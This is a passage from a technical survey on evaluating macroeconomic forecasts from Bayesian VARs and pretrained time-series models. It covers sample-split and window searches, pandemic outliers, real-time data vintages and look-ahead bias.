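Hansen and Timmermann studied US inflation using the kind of data found in large VARs. They added four factors, extracted from 131 monthly series, to an autoregression with two lags, on data from 1960 to 2007. The p-value is close to 1 if the evaluation starts in 1973 but falls below 0.10 for start dates in the early 1980s, so a researcher who began there could have concluded that the factors help. The smallest p-value over all splits, given as 0.023 in one place and 0.018 in another, is not significant at the 5% level after the correction. Discarding all data before 1983 does not produce evidence that the factors help either.

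The correction applies to least-squares regressions, so it does not give valid critical values for a Bayesian VAR. The advice to split early also needs care when models differ in size, because an early start adds forecasts made with the shortest training samples, and short samples reduce accuracy most for the model with the most coefficients. A researcher who wants to know how a large VAR would perform with today's long samples may prefer a later start, even though it leaves fewer forecasts to score.

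### Searching over window lengths

Researchers who use a rolling window can similarly search over its length. Rossi and Inoue (2012) point out in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that a researcher who tries many lengths and reports the best will find predictability too often, while one who tries a single arbitrary length may miss predictability that exists.

They measured the first danger using samples of 200 observations and every window length from 30 to 170. Tests with a nominal size of 5% falsely rejected 17.5% of the time for non-nested models and 19.9% for nested ones. Trying only five lengths still gave false rejection rates of 12.9% and 14.5%. Larger samples do not solve the problem, because the rate for the Diebold-Mariano test approaches about 26% as the sample grows.

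In a simulation of the second danger, the extra predictor helped in only the first 80 of 200 periods. The nested-model test detected this benefit 92.5% of the time with a 20-period window, but 23.2% of the time with an 80-period window.

Rossi and Inoue propose computing the test statistic for every training-window length between 15% and 85% of the sample, then using either the largest value or the average. Each of these two tests has its own critical values. For a two-sided comparison of non-nested models at the 5% level, the largest absolute $t$-ratio must exceed 2.75 instead of 1.96. In the simulation with the short-lived predictor, the largest-value test rejected 93.5% of the time and the average test 64.7%.

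In their application, they test whether economic models can forecast monthly exchange rates better than a random walk without drift. One model uses the difference between two countries' interest rates. The other uses differences in inflation and in the output gap (output relative to its trend), as in a rule for setting interest rates. The data run from 1973 to 2008 and give 17 combinations of country and model. With a conventional ten-year window, the economic model is significantly better in four of them. The largest-value test finds 13, mostly because of short windows. The average test finds four, though not the same four.

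The first corrected test shows predictability for at least one window length, which suggests that the relationships are unstable. But a forecaster in 1983 would not have known which length to use, and the average test gives little reason to expect a typical length to succeed. Rossi and Inoue acknowledge that testing 17 combinations is also a search.

Searching over window lengths causes a further problem under Giacomini and White's null hypothesis, which is that two models forecast equally well with their estimated coefficients. In the earlier example with a mean of 0.2, the two models are equally accurate only with a window of 25 observations, so a test on a large enough sample will inevitably reject equal accuracy at some other length. For this null hypothesis, Rossi and Inoue therefore use the smallest absolute $t$-ratio across lengths and reject only if it is significant.

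### Why the period matters in macroeconomics

US data since 1960 contain a few long episodes that differ sharply from one another:

- From about 1985 to 2007, output and inflation moved so little that a naive forecast was hard to beat.
- The recession of 2007–2009 rewarded models that included credit spreads or allowed volatility to rise.
- The federal funds rate was close to zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, and again from March 2020 to March 2022.
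- The pandemic produced record monthly movements in the spring of 2020, in both directions.
- Inflation rose in 2021, peaked at about 9% in mid-2022 and fell back in 2023. A model trained only on data since 1990 had never seen anything similar.

An evaluation with 400 monthly forecasts may cover only three recessions and one large rise in inflation. If a model does well in recessions, its average score depends on how many recessions the chosen years include.

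The years of near-zero interest rates can distort scores for the interest rate in particular. Suppose two models both predict no change and the rate doesn't move, but one has a predictive standard deviation half as large as the other's. That model scores 0.69 log points higher each month, or 58 over seven years, even though the rate provided almost no information about the models' economic content during that period.

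These years may also affect comparisons of model size. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023) reports point forecasts from July 2001 to December 2019. One month ahead, the ratio of its conventionally estimated small model's error measure to a large model's was 1.01 for unemployment, 0.89 for inflation and 0.50 for the interest rate. A year ahead, the ratios were 1.12, 0.84 and 0.63. The interest rate was near zero for over a third of this period. A large model has many more coefficients that can lead it to predict movements that did not happen, which may explain part of the small model's advantage.

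*Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) scores quarterly forecasts of inflation, GDP growth and unemployment from 1977 to early 2022. Its models estimate the shape of the shock distribution from the data, and all of them beat a large VAR with stochastic volatility and normal shocks on joint log scores. The medium-sized version did best. But most of the lead came from the financial crisis and the pandemic, so the average score is a poor guide to the models' advantage in an ordinary year.

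### Testing for changes in the ranking

A plot of cumulative scores shows when one model gained on the other, but some of its bends are due to chance. The fluctuation test of Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi, from *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010), checks whether the relative accuracy of two models differs from zero at any point in the evaluation. It applies a Diebold-Mariano statistic to a moving block of $m$ loss differences:

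$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{m}}\sum_{s=t-m+1}^{t} d_s,$$

where $\hat\omega$ is the long-run standard deviation of the differences. The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at every date. The test rejects it if the largest $|F_t|$ exceeds a critical value, which is above 1.96 because the test looks at many blocks. An implementation in the statistical language R by Krueger lets the user set the block to between 10% and 90% of the evaluation sample.

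Suppose there are 160 independent loss differences, with a mean of 0.5 in the first half of the evaluation, −0.5 in the second, and a standard deviation of 1 within each half. The overall average is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test detects no difference between the models. With blocks of 80 forecasts, $F_t$ is about 4.0 for the first half and −4.0 for the second. These values use the full-sample standard deviation, which the reversal raises to 1.12.

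Giacomini and Rossi also propose a one-time reversal test. Its alternative hypothesis is that one model was always better, or that the ranking switched once. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural breaks to the mean of the loss differences instead.

Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, stresses that breaks in the economy's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in the models' ranking. With an expanding window, a larger model can overtake a smaller one simply because its estimates become less noisy. A break may also worsen both models' forecasts equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

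Extreme observations can make the fluctuation test misleading. If one loss difference in the second half of the example were 100, the full-sample standard deviation would rise to about 8. The statistic for the first half would then fall from 4.0 to 0.56, hiding a real difference from decades earlier. The outlier would also stay in the moving block for 80 quarters, so a single event would look like a lasting advantage.

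### How a few months of 2020 dominate the scores

The US unemployment rate rose by about 10 percentage points in April 2020, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change. Payroll employment fell by about 15%, nearly 16 times the previous record decline.

A single month can dominate the MSFE. Suppose a VAR makes 240 monthly forecasts of unemployment with a typical error of 0.15 points, except for one error of 10 during the lockdowns. That month accounts for 95% of the total squared error and raises the RMSFE from 0.15 to 0.66. A rival model with an error of 9.5 in that month would reduce the total by 9.75. The other 239 months contribute only 5.4, so even perfect forecasts in all of them could not make up the difference. But no VAR could have predicted the lockdowns, so the rival's smaller error is mostly luck.

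Large errors affect log scores even more when the predictive density is narrow. An error of 10 lowers the log score by about 2,200 points if the standard deviation is 0.15, and by about 560 if it is 0.3. Scores that include 2020 therefore largely measure how much probability each model assigned to events far outside its training data.

Leaving those months out of the average for every model solves the scoring problem, and reporting results with and without them shows how much they matter. But those months are also in the training samples for all later forecasts.

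### How they distort the estimates

Least squares gives great weight to observations with extreme predictor values. Consider a series with variance 1 that follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.5, observed for 400 months. If it then drops to −50 and rebounds to 10 the next month, adding that pair to the regression changes the estimated coefficient from 0.5 to −0.10.

VARs with constant variances behaved similarly in practice. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, estimated models with 16 monthly US variables on data up to April 2020. The constant-variance VAR's median forecast for payroll growth in May was −136% at an annual rate, equivalent to a further fall of about 11% in one month. With stochastic volatility the forecast was −17.8%, but payrolls actually rose that month.

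The pandemic observations also distort the choice of prior. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, chose the tightness of a Minnesota prior from the data, for a small monthly VAR of unemployment, employment, consumption and prices. When they treated March to May 2020 as ordinary months, the estimated $\lambda$ rose substantially, because fitting the movements in those months requires coefficients far from their prior values. The model's responses to an unemployment shock became explosive.

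### Dropping, rescaling or modelling the outliers

The simplest remedy, which Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song suggested, is to leave the worst months out of the estimation. Lenza and Primiceri instead keep them but let the size of the shocks change:

$$y_t = c + A_1y_{t-1} + \dots + A_py_{t-p} + s_tu_t.$$

The factor $s_t$ is 1 before March 2020 and takes a separate value in each of March, April and May. After that it decays towards 1. Dividing both sides by $s_t$ gives a standard VAR in rescaled data, so the conjugate formulas still apply and the researcher can estimate the factors along with $\lambda$. The estimates for the three months were about 17, 70 and 20. An observation with a factor of 20 gets 1/400 of the usual weight. In the autoregression above, that weight would bring the estimated coefficient back to 0.49.

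Rescaling the pandemic data and dropping it gave very similar coefficients. Their predictive densities differ because a model estimated without the pandemic data projects normal volatility into the future. Lenza and Primiceri concluded in their 2020 paper that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it may do so.

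In 2020, researchers could not be sure how much wider the densities should be. With data ending in May, the rate of decay came entirely from a prior centred on 20% a month. At that rate, a factor of 20 in May 2020 falls to 16.2 in June and is still 2.3 a year later. The method also scales every shock by the same factor and requires the researcher to specify when the turbulence began.

Outlier-robust stochastic volatility estimates when jumps in volatility occurred, so researchers don't have to specify the dates. In Carriero and colleagues' pandemic study, the model adds the rare one-period jumps described earlier, along with more frequent small ones, to each variable's volatility. The study compares it with ordinary stochastic volatility and with a version that treats observations as missing if they are more than five interquartile ranges from the series median. The table shows the estimated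 volatility of payroll growth at its peak in spring 2020.

| Model | Total volatility | Part the model expects to last |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stochastic volatility | about 60 | about 60 |
| Outlier-robust stochastic volatility | about 90 | about 12 |
| Extreme values treated as missing | about 8 | about 8 |

The ordinary model's estimate was still near 20 in September. The outlier-robust model gives similar point forecasts (−20.1% for payrolls in May) but much narrower predictive densities.

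Unlike the other methods, treating outliers as missing replaces the extreme value with an estimate, so forecasts start from more normal conditions. Reducing an observation's weight protects the coefficients, but forecasts still start from that observation. In the autoregression above, a forecast made after the drop to −50 is −25 even with the correct coefficient.

However, this version does not allow for further outliers. From March 2020 to February 2021, its cumulative one-step log score was about 950 points below that of ordinary stochastic volatility. A simpler outlier-robust model with only the rare large jumps scored best. Almost all of its lead came from March to June 2020, and without those months the outlier-robust models fit about as well as the ordinary one.

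The ranking also varies between periods in earlier decades. The model with rare jumps fits best in 1975–1984 and 2008–2014, while ordinary stochastic volatility fits best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* also finds signs of rare extreme observations in data that end before the pandemic. In forecasts from 1975 to 2017, Carriero and colleagues found that the version with both components was about as accurate as ordinary stochastic volatility at short horizons. Its CRPS was 2% to 6% lower at 12 months and up to 15% lower at 24 months, with the largest gains for real income. Allowing for outliers therefore seems to do little harm to forecast accuracy in normal times.

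In a comparison of model sizes, every model has to use the same volatility specification, including the same treatment of outliers. The effect of that treatment can also depend on model size. Elena Bobeica and Benny Hartwig found that a large VAR with normal shocks gave stable forecasts after the pandemic if its prior was tighter than usual.

### Three against 20 variables, before and during the pandemic

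Sznajderska and Haug (2023), in *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic*, compare a 3-variable VAR (industrial production, consumer prices and a short-term interest rate) with a 20-variable one. The interest rate is a "shadow" rate, an estimate that can fall below zero when the actual rate cannot. Their data start in 1990, and they give the pandemic data no special treatment. The table gives the large model's RMSFE divided by the small model's.

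| Target | Before, 1 month | Before, 6 months | During, 1 month | During, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.58 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 1.03 | 2.11 | 1.38 |
| Interest rate | 0.82 | 0.91 | 4.02 | 2.92 |

Before the pandemic, the large model forecast production and the interest rate somewhat better than the small one. During the pandemic, the small model forecast all three targets better, and its one-month-ahead errors for the interest rate were about a quarter of the large model's.

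This reversal is weaker evidence about model size than it looks. There are only 25 monthly forecast origins in the first period (January 2017 to January 2019) and 13 in the second (May 2020 to May 2021). Of the 30 significance tests, 6 reject equal accuracy. Five favour the large model's point forecasts before the pandemic, and one favours the small model during it. The ratio of 4.02 has a p-value of 0.27. Even before the pandemic the evidence is mixed, since the CRPS for the interest rate favoured the small model by 6.5% to 10.5%.

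The second evaluation also does not score forecasts for the crash months, March and April 2020, although those months enter the training data and the lags from which the forecasts start. The 20-variable model includes payrolls, unemployment and capacity utilisation, so it has many more extreme values among its predictors. The comparison therefore shows that untreated outliers can harm forecasts from a large constant-variance VAR more than those from a smaller one, but not whether a large VAR with rescaled or outlier-robust shocks would have lost its earlier advantage.

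Sznajderska and Haug prefer the small model because it performs similarly to the large one and is quicker to estimate. In their own tests of point forecasts before the pandemic, however, the large model does better, at least for the interest rate. The paper's text describes expanding training windows, but the notes to its tables describe rolling ones, with start dates that move forward.

### Reporting results by period

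Recent studies handle the pandemic in different ways. The December 2025 version of *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* avoids it by ending the evaluation in 2013. Chi and colleagues include it in a single test period from 2000 to 2024. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, from April 2026, reports results separately for normal times, the financial crisis and the pandemic, and plots cumulative squared errors and log scores for each.

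Separate results for each period are the most informative of these options because readers can see whether a model's lead comes from one episode, but each period then has fewer forecasts. The 2026 study's pandemic period has eight quarters, from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2021, and Carriero and colleagues consider even their 12 pandemic months too few for formal inference about average accuracy. Ending the pandemic period in mid-2020 rather than at the end of 2021 can change which model appears to handle it best, so researchers should fix the dates before looking at the scores or show that moving them makes little difference.

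## Using only what was known at the time

Most out-of-sample exercises exclude later periods from each training sample but take all their figures from a recent dataset. Statistical agencies revise many series for years after first publishing them, so the models are trained on and forecast from figures that nobody had at the time. Economists call such an exercise pseudo-real-time or pseudo-out-of-sample.

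Estimates of US GDP growth can change substantially after they are first published. In January 2009, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the fourth quarter of 2008. It revised the fall to 6.2% a month later and to 8.9% in July 2011, and the current figure is about 8.5%. Revisions can even change the sign of growth, as in the first quarter of 2014, when an apparent expansion became a contraction (Kuang, 2026, *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*). Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite evidence that the average absolute revision to annualized GDP growth exceeds one percentage point.

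Data revisions affect both a forecast and its measured accuracy. A model that predicts growth by multiplying the previous quarter's figure by 0.4 would give a forecast for the first quarter of 2009 that is 1.9 points lower if it used today's figure for the fourth quarter of 2008 instead of the one published in January 2009. A forecast of −4% for that fourth quarter would be far more accurate than one of −8% when judged by the January 2009 estimate, but far less accurate when judged by the current one.

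### A vintage for every forecast origin

A true real-time exercise uses a separate data vintage at each forecast origin and re-estimates every model on it. Agencies revise old figures as well as recent ones, so a new vintage can change the whole history.

Vintages also reproduce publication delays. The FRED-MD vintage for January 2000 ends in December 1999, so a forecast for February has to cover January as well. Some series lag by another month or more. The oil price for a month may be available before inflation for that month, so the series end at different dates, which forecasters call a ragged edge.

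A VAR can fill the gaps itself. Let $y_1$ hold the missing values for a month and $y_2$ the published ones, with forecasts $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and a shock covariance matrix divided into matching blocks. The missing values are then normal with

$$\text{mean } \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(y_2 - \mu_2) \quad\text{and variance}\quad \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}.$$

If two variables have shocks with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and the published one is 2 above its forecast, the estimate for the missing one rises by 1.2 and its variance falls to 0.64. Drawing the missing values along with the parameters carries this remaining uncertainty into the predictive density. More simply, *MACROCAST* repeats the last value of a series that is one month late and excludes series with longer delays. The last value of a growth rate with little autocorrelation is a poor guess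 for the next one.

The researcher also has to state which release counts as the outcome. Policymakers react to first releases, but these are noisy. The latest figures use more complete information, but they may reflect changes in definitions that no forecaster could have foreseen. As a compromise, *MACROCAST* uses the vintage published about six months after the target month.

Even with the right vintages, a standard VAR treats all its data as equally reliable, although the last few observations are early estimates and most of the others have been revised many times. Suppose growth has variance 1 and follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.5, and early estimates add noise with variance 0.5. The best coefficient on an early estimate is 0.33. A model trained on revised data will use 0.5, which raises the expected squared error by 5%. Michael Clements, whose method Kuang uses as a benchmark,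 avoids the mismatch by training the model on figures that have been revised as little as those the forecast starts from.

### Do model rankings change?

Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, ran the same comparison twice, once with the vintage available at each forecast origin and once with truncated data from the final vintage. The smallest VAR contains the three target variables: inflation, a short-term interest rate and unemployment. A six-variable VAR adds stock prices, industrial production and a long-term interest rate, and an 11-variable VAR also includes the oil price, an exchange rate, loans, money and a term spread. Each size has constant or drifting coefficients, with or without five principal components from the remaining series, for a total of 12 models. All have stochastic volatility and two lags. The data end in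 January 2019, and both exercises evaluate forecasts against the final vintage.

Pfarrhofer ranked the models each month by their cumulative joint log scores for the three targets, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

For the US, the rankings mostly agreed, and the correlation was close to 1 after 2010. But for one-quarter forecasts, it dropped to around zero during and just after the recession of 2007–2009. In the euro area, the rankings at short horizons often differed widely. The one-month correlation was around zero during and between the two recessions and was negative at times, while the one-quarter correlation turned negative after the European debt crisis. For one-year forecasts, the euro-area rankings agreed closely for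 most of the period.

The best model size also differed between the two exercises. In the pseudo-real-time exercise, which used truncated final data, smaller VARs with constant coefficients and no principal components did best in the euro area at one month and one quarter. In real time, the 11-variable VAR with drifting coefficients and principal components was best for most of the period. At the one-month horizon, the 3-variable VAR with constant coefficients and no principal components ranked first in the pseudo-real-time exercise but second to last in the real-time one.

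Larger datasets may have helped because series that were already available could substitute for missing ones. This would fit the US results, where fewer values are missing and the models with principal components ranked lowest at short horizons. But revisions and missing data both change at once in the study, so their effects cannot be separated. Predictive densities for the interest rate were also wider in real time, although revisions barely affect it, which suggests that revisions may not be the only cause of the widening.

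The euro-area reversal is also weaker evidence than it appears from the rankings, because the first training samples cover only about five years and a rank correlation can be low just because the models are nearly tied. On the other hand, rankings can agree on joint scores but differ for individual variables. In the US, for example, the two rankings of one-month point forecasts were almost unrelated before the 2007–2009 recession.

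### Forecasting a figure that will be revised

A predictive density that suits the first release is usually too narrow for a later one. Let $m$ be the point forecast, $E$ the error in predicting the first release and $D$ the revision between that release and a later one. The later release is $B = m + E + D$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(B - m) = \mathrm{Var}(E) + \mathrm{Var}(D) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(E, D).$$

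In an example from Kuang, $E$ and $D$ each have variance 1 and their covariance ranges from −0.1 to 0.8, so the variance of $E + D$ ranges from 1.8 to 3.6. A 90% interval for the first release would contain the later figure 78% of the time when the covariance is −0.1 and 61% of the time when it is 0.8.

Kuang's method turns a point forecast from any model, including a VAR, into a density for the later release:

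1. Estimate the distribution of $E$ from past forecasts and first releases.
2. Regress past revisions on first releases, with a separate intercept for each calendar month.
3. For each possible $E$, compute the implied first release $m + E$, predict its revision from the regression, and add the two.

The second step does not need past forecasts, so it can use much older data. For the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, Kuang typically had 258 revisions but only 49 months with both a forecast error and a revision.

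The application predicts whether US inflation is speeding up or slowing down, measured as the change between successive three-month inflation rates after the next annual update. It uses four price indices and 134 outcomes from 2022 to 2025. Kuang scores 90% intervals by their width plus 20 times the distance by which any outcome falls outside. On this score, the new method did 27% to 28% better than a stochastic volatility model of successive releases. When Kuang gave recent forecast errors more weight, both methods' intervals contained 124 outcomes, but the new method's were 34% to 36% narrower.

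Part of this lead may come from the point forecasts, because Kuang's method starts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's inflation estimates while the rival model produces its own. A cleaner test compares Kuang's method with and without the additional revision records. Adding the records lowered the average score from 5.03 to 2.67 for core PCE inflation, but only from 3.13 to 3.08 for core consumer price inflation. The core PCE averages cover only 21 outcomes, and much of the improvement came from avoiding a few large misses.

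Ignoring the relationship between errors and revisions can also produce false confidence. The forecast for June 2025 showed core PCE inflation slowing by 1.56 points. Treating $E$ and $D$ as independent gave a 98.4% probability of slowing, but the later release showed a slight acceleration.

### Leaks in data preparation

Researchers can let in later information before estimation, even if they tune the prior inside the loop and choose the variables in advance. Seasonal adjustment, for example, estimates the normal pattern for each month from earlier and later data, so today's adjusted figure for June 2009 depends partly on later years. Using published vintages avoids this, but if the vintages contain unadjusted data, the researcher has to adjust each one separately.

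Scaling the data with full-sample means and standard deviations also leaks future information into the forecasts. Pfarrhofer avoids this by standardising each vintage separately. Suppose inflation averages 4% before the forecast origin and 2% over an equally long period afterwards, so the full-sample mean is 3%. A prior that pulls the model's intercept towards zero in the standardised data then pulls the forecasts towards 3% instead of 4%. Forecasting 3% instead of 4% would halve the average error. With least squares and an unrestricted intercept, scaling would make no difference to the forecasts.

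The residual variances in the Minnesota prior can leak future information in the same way. In the earlier unemployment example, one lockdown month raised the root mean squared error from 0.15 to 0.66. If the researcher estimates $\sigma$ for unemployment on the full sample and the estimate rises by the same proportion, the prior variance on unemployment's lags in an interest rate equation falls by a factor of about 20, even for forecasts made in 1990.

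Principal components and outlier thresholds computed on the full sample also bring later data into earlier forecasts. The choice of series can rely on hindsight too. Pfarrhofer uses 99 US series with consistent coverage, but a forecaster in 2000 could not have known which series would continue. *MACROCAST* adds each series when it first appears in FRED-MD, but acknowledges that its transformations and list of excluded series rely on information from the full revised sample.

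### Models that have seen the future

Technology companies have recently released neural networks trained in advance on huge collections of time series. Examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. The user supplies a series' history and gets a forecast without estimating anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, write such a forecast as

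$$\hat y_{t,h}(\tau) = f_{\theta_\tau}(X_{\le t}; h),$$

where $X_{\le t}$ is the history up to the forecast origin and $\theta_\tau$ holds the parameters, learned from data up to date $\tau$. Cutting off the history at $t$ is not enough if $\tau$ is later, because the parameters may already reflect the outcomes.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) compares several of these models with a Bayesian VAR on 120 FRED-MD series. The VAR has six lags, a conjugate prior with tightness chosen by marginal likelihood, and the two additions that favour persistent behaviour. Its training window starts in 1960 and expands. The main evaluation runs from 1985 to 2019, and the paper uses revised data throughout.

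The listed training data for at least three of the pretrained models, including Moirai, contain many of these series. MACROCAST, by the same three economists, is meant to remove this advantage. It is a small network with about one million parameters, first trained on ten million simulated series. At each forecast origin, it then trains for about nine minutes on artificial data built from the vintage available at that date. Most of these data come from Bayesian VARs, factor models and autoregressions fitted to the vintage, and the rest from reshuffled blocks of the vintage. The evaluation covers 123 series from August 1999 to December 2024.

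The table gives each model's median root mean squared error across series, relative to a first-order autoregression. The two studies specify their factor models differently.

| Model | Revised data, 1 month | Revised data, 3 months | Revised data, 12 months | Real time, 1 month | Real time, 3 months | Real time, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |
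| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Chronos, first version | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.993 | – | – | – |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| MACROCAST | – | – | – | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

On revised data, both versions of Chronos beat the Bayesian VAR at every horizon. Carriero and colleagues still consider the VAR more reliable than the first generation of pretrained models, which sometimes make very large errors. This criticism applies to TimesFM but not to Chronos. TimesFM's one-month error for its worst series is 48% above the autoregression's, compared with 16% for the VAR, while Chronos's worst result is only 9% above.

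Estimating the VAR on data up to 2022 gave it the same kind of hindsight as the pretrained models, as a test of how much hindsight helps. The VAR's accuracy improved dramatically, and it clearly beat the pretrained models. However, this probably exaggerates how much those models gain from having seen the data, because a VAR with 120 variables and six lags has 721 coefficients per equation for about 750 months, so it can fit the scored outcomes very closely. A network trained on many other series as well is less able to do this.

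They also used TimesFM and Moirai to predict the VAR's residuals and added these predictions to its forecasts. With TimesFM, the median relative error three months ahead fell from 0.970 to 0.956, lower than for either model alone. But any leak of later data into TimesFM would also affect the combined forecasts, and it could explain why TimesFM anticipated the housing collapse of 2007–2009, which the econometric models missed.

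In the real-time study, MACROCAST had a lower median error than the Bayesian VAR at every horizon. One month ahead, MACROCAST beat the autoregression for 86% of the series, while the VAR beat it for 53%. At 12 months, the shares were about 75% and 17%. The result varies by target. The table shows relative errors one month ahead.

| Target | Bayesian VAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
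| Payroll employment | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.557 | 0.874 | 0.863 |

The VAR may also have been a weak benchmark. Carriero and colleagues link its poor interest rate forecasts to the transformations that make every series stationary. The VAR also has constant variances, although its training data include January to June 2020, which the study excludes from the scores. A Bayesian VAR with outlier-robust volatility would be a stronger benchmark. Both studies score only point forecasts, so they do not show whether pretrained models give better predictive densities.

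Chronos-2's one-month-ahead forecasts beat the autoregression's by 5.5% on revised data and by 2.3% in real time. Revisions and publication delays may explain some of the difference, but the two evaluations also cover different years. The real-time result could still benefit from hindsight, because the study uses Chronos-2's released parameters, which may reflect data from any of the evaluation years.

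Training on future data does not always improve forecasts, however. Chen and colleagues took models of stock returns with separate versions trained up to successive year-ends. They compared the version available at each forecast date with versions trained up to three years further. For the US, the later versions had higher mean squared errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. If $e$ is the original forecast error and $r$ is the change in the forecast, the new squared error is

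$$(e - r)^2 = e^2 - 2er + r^2.$$

Later training therefore helps only if the average of $2er$ exceeds the average of $r^2$. In these data, the forecasts changed a lot but not often enough in the right direction. The effects were mixed when the training data came from around the world. Stock returns are much harder to predict than most macroeconomic series, so the result may not carry over to FRED-MD. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports a significant benefit from look-ahead in a financial forecasting test with language models, whose training text can contain information about later events.

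One fair test is to score only outcomes after the pretrained model's training cutoff, but this leaves few forecasts. Chronos-2 appeared in October 2025, so there is only about a year of later monthly data. In the earlier Diebold-Mariano example, the $t$-ratio of 1.67 with 100 forecasts would fall to 0.58 with 12.

The alternative is to train a separate model for each date. *DatedGPT* does this for language models, with 12 versions whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. A forecaster could use the 2013 version from the start of 2014 and switch to a newer one each year, giving more than a decade of forecasts. For macroeconomic data, the training sets also need to contain the figures as first published, because the 2008 GDP figures available in 2013 had been revised since a forecaster saw them in early 2009.
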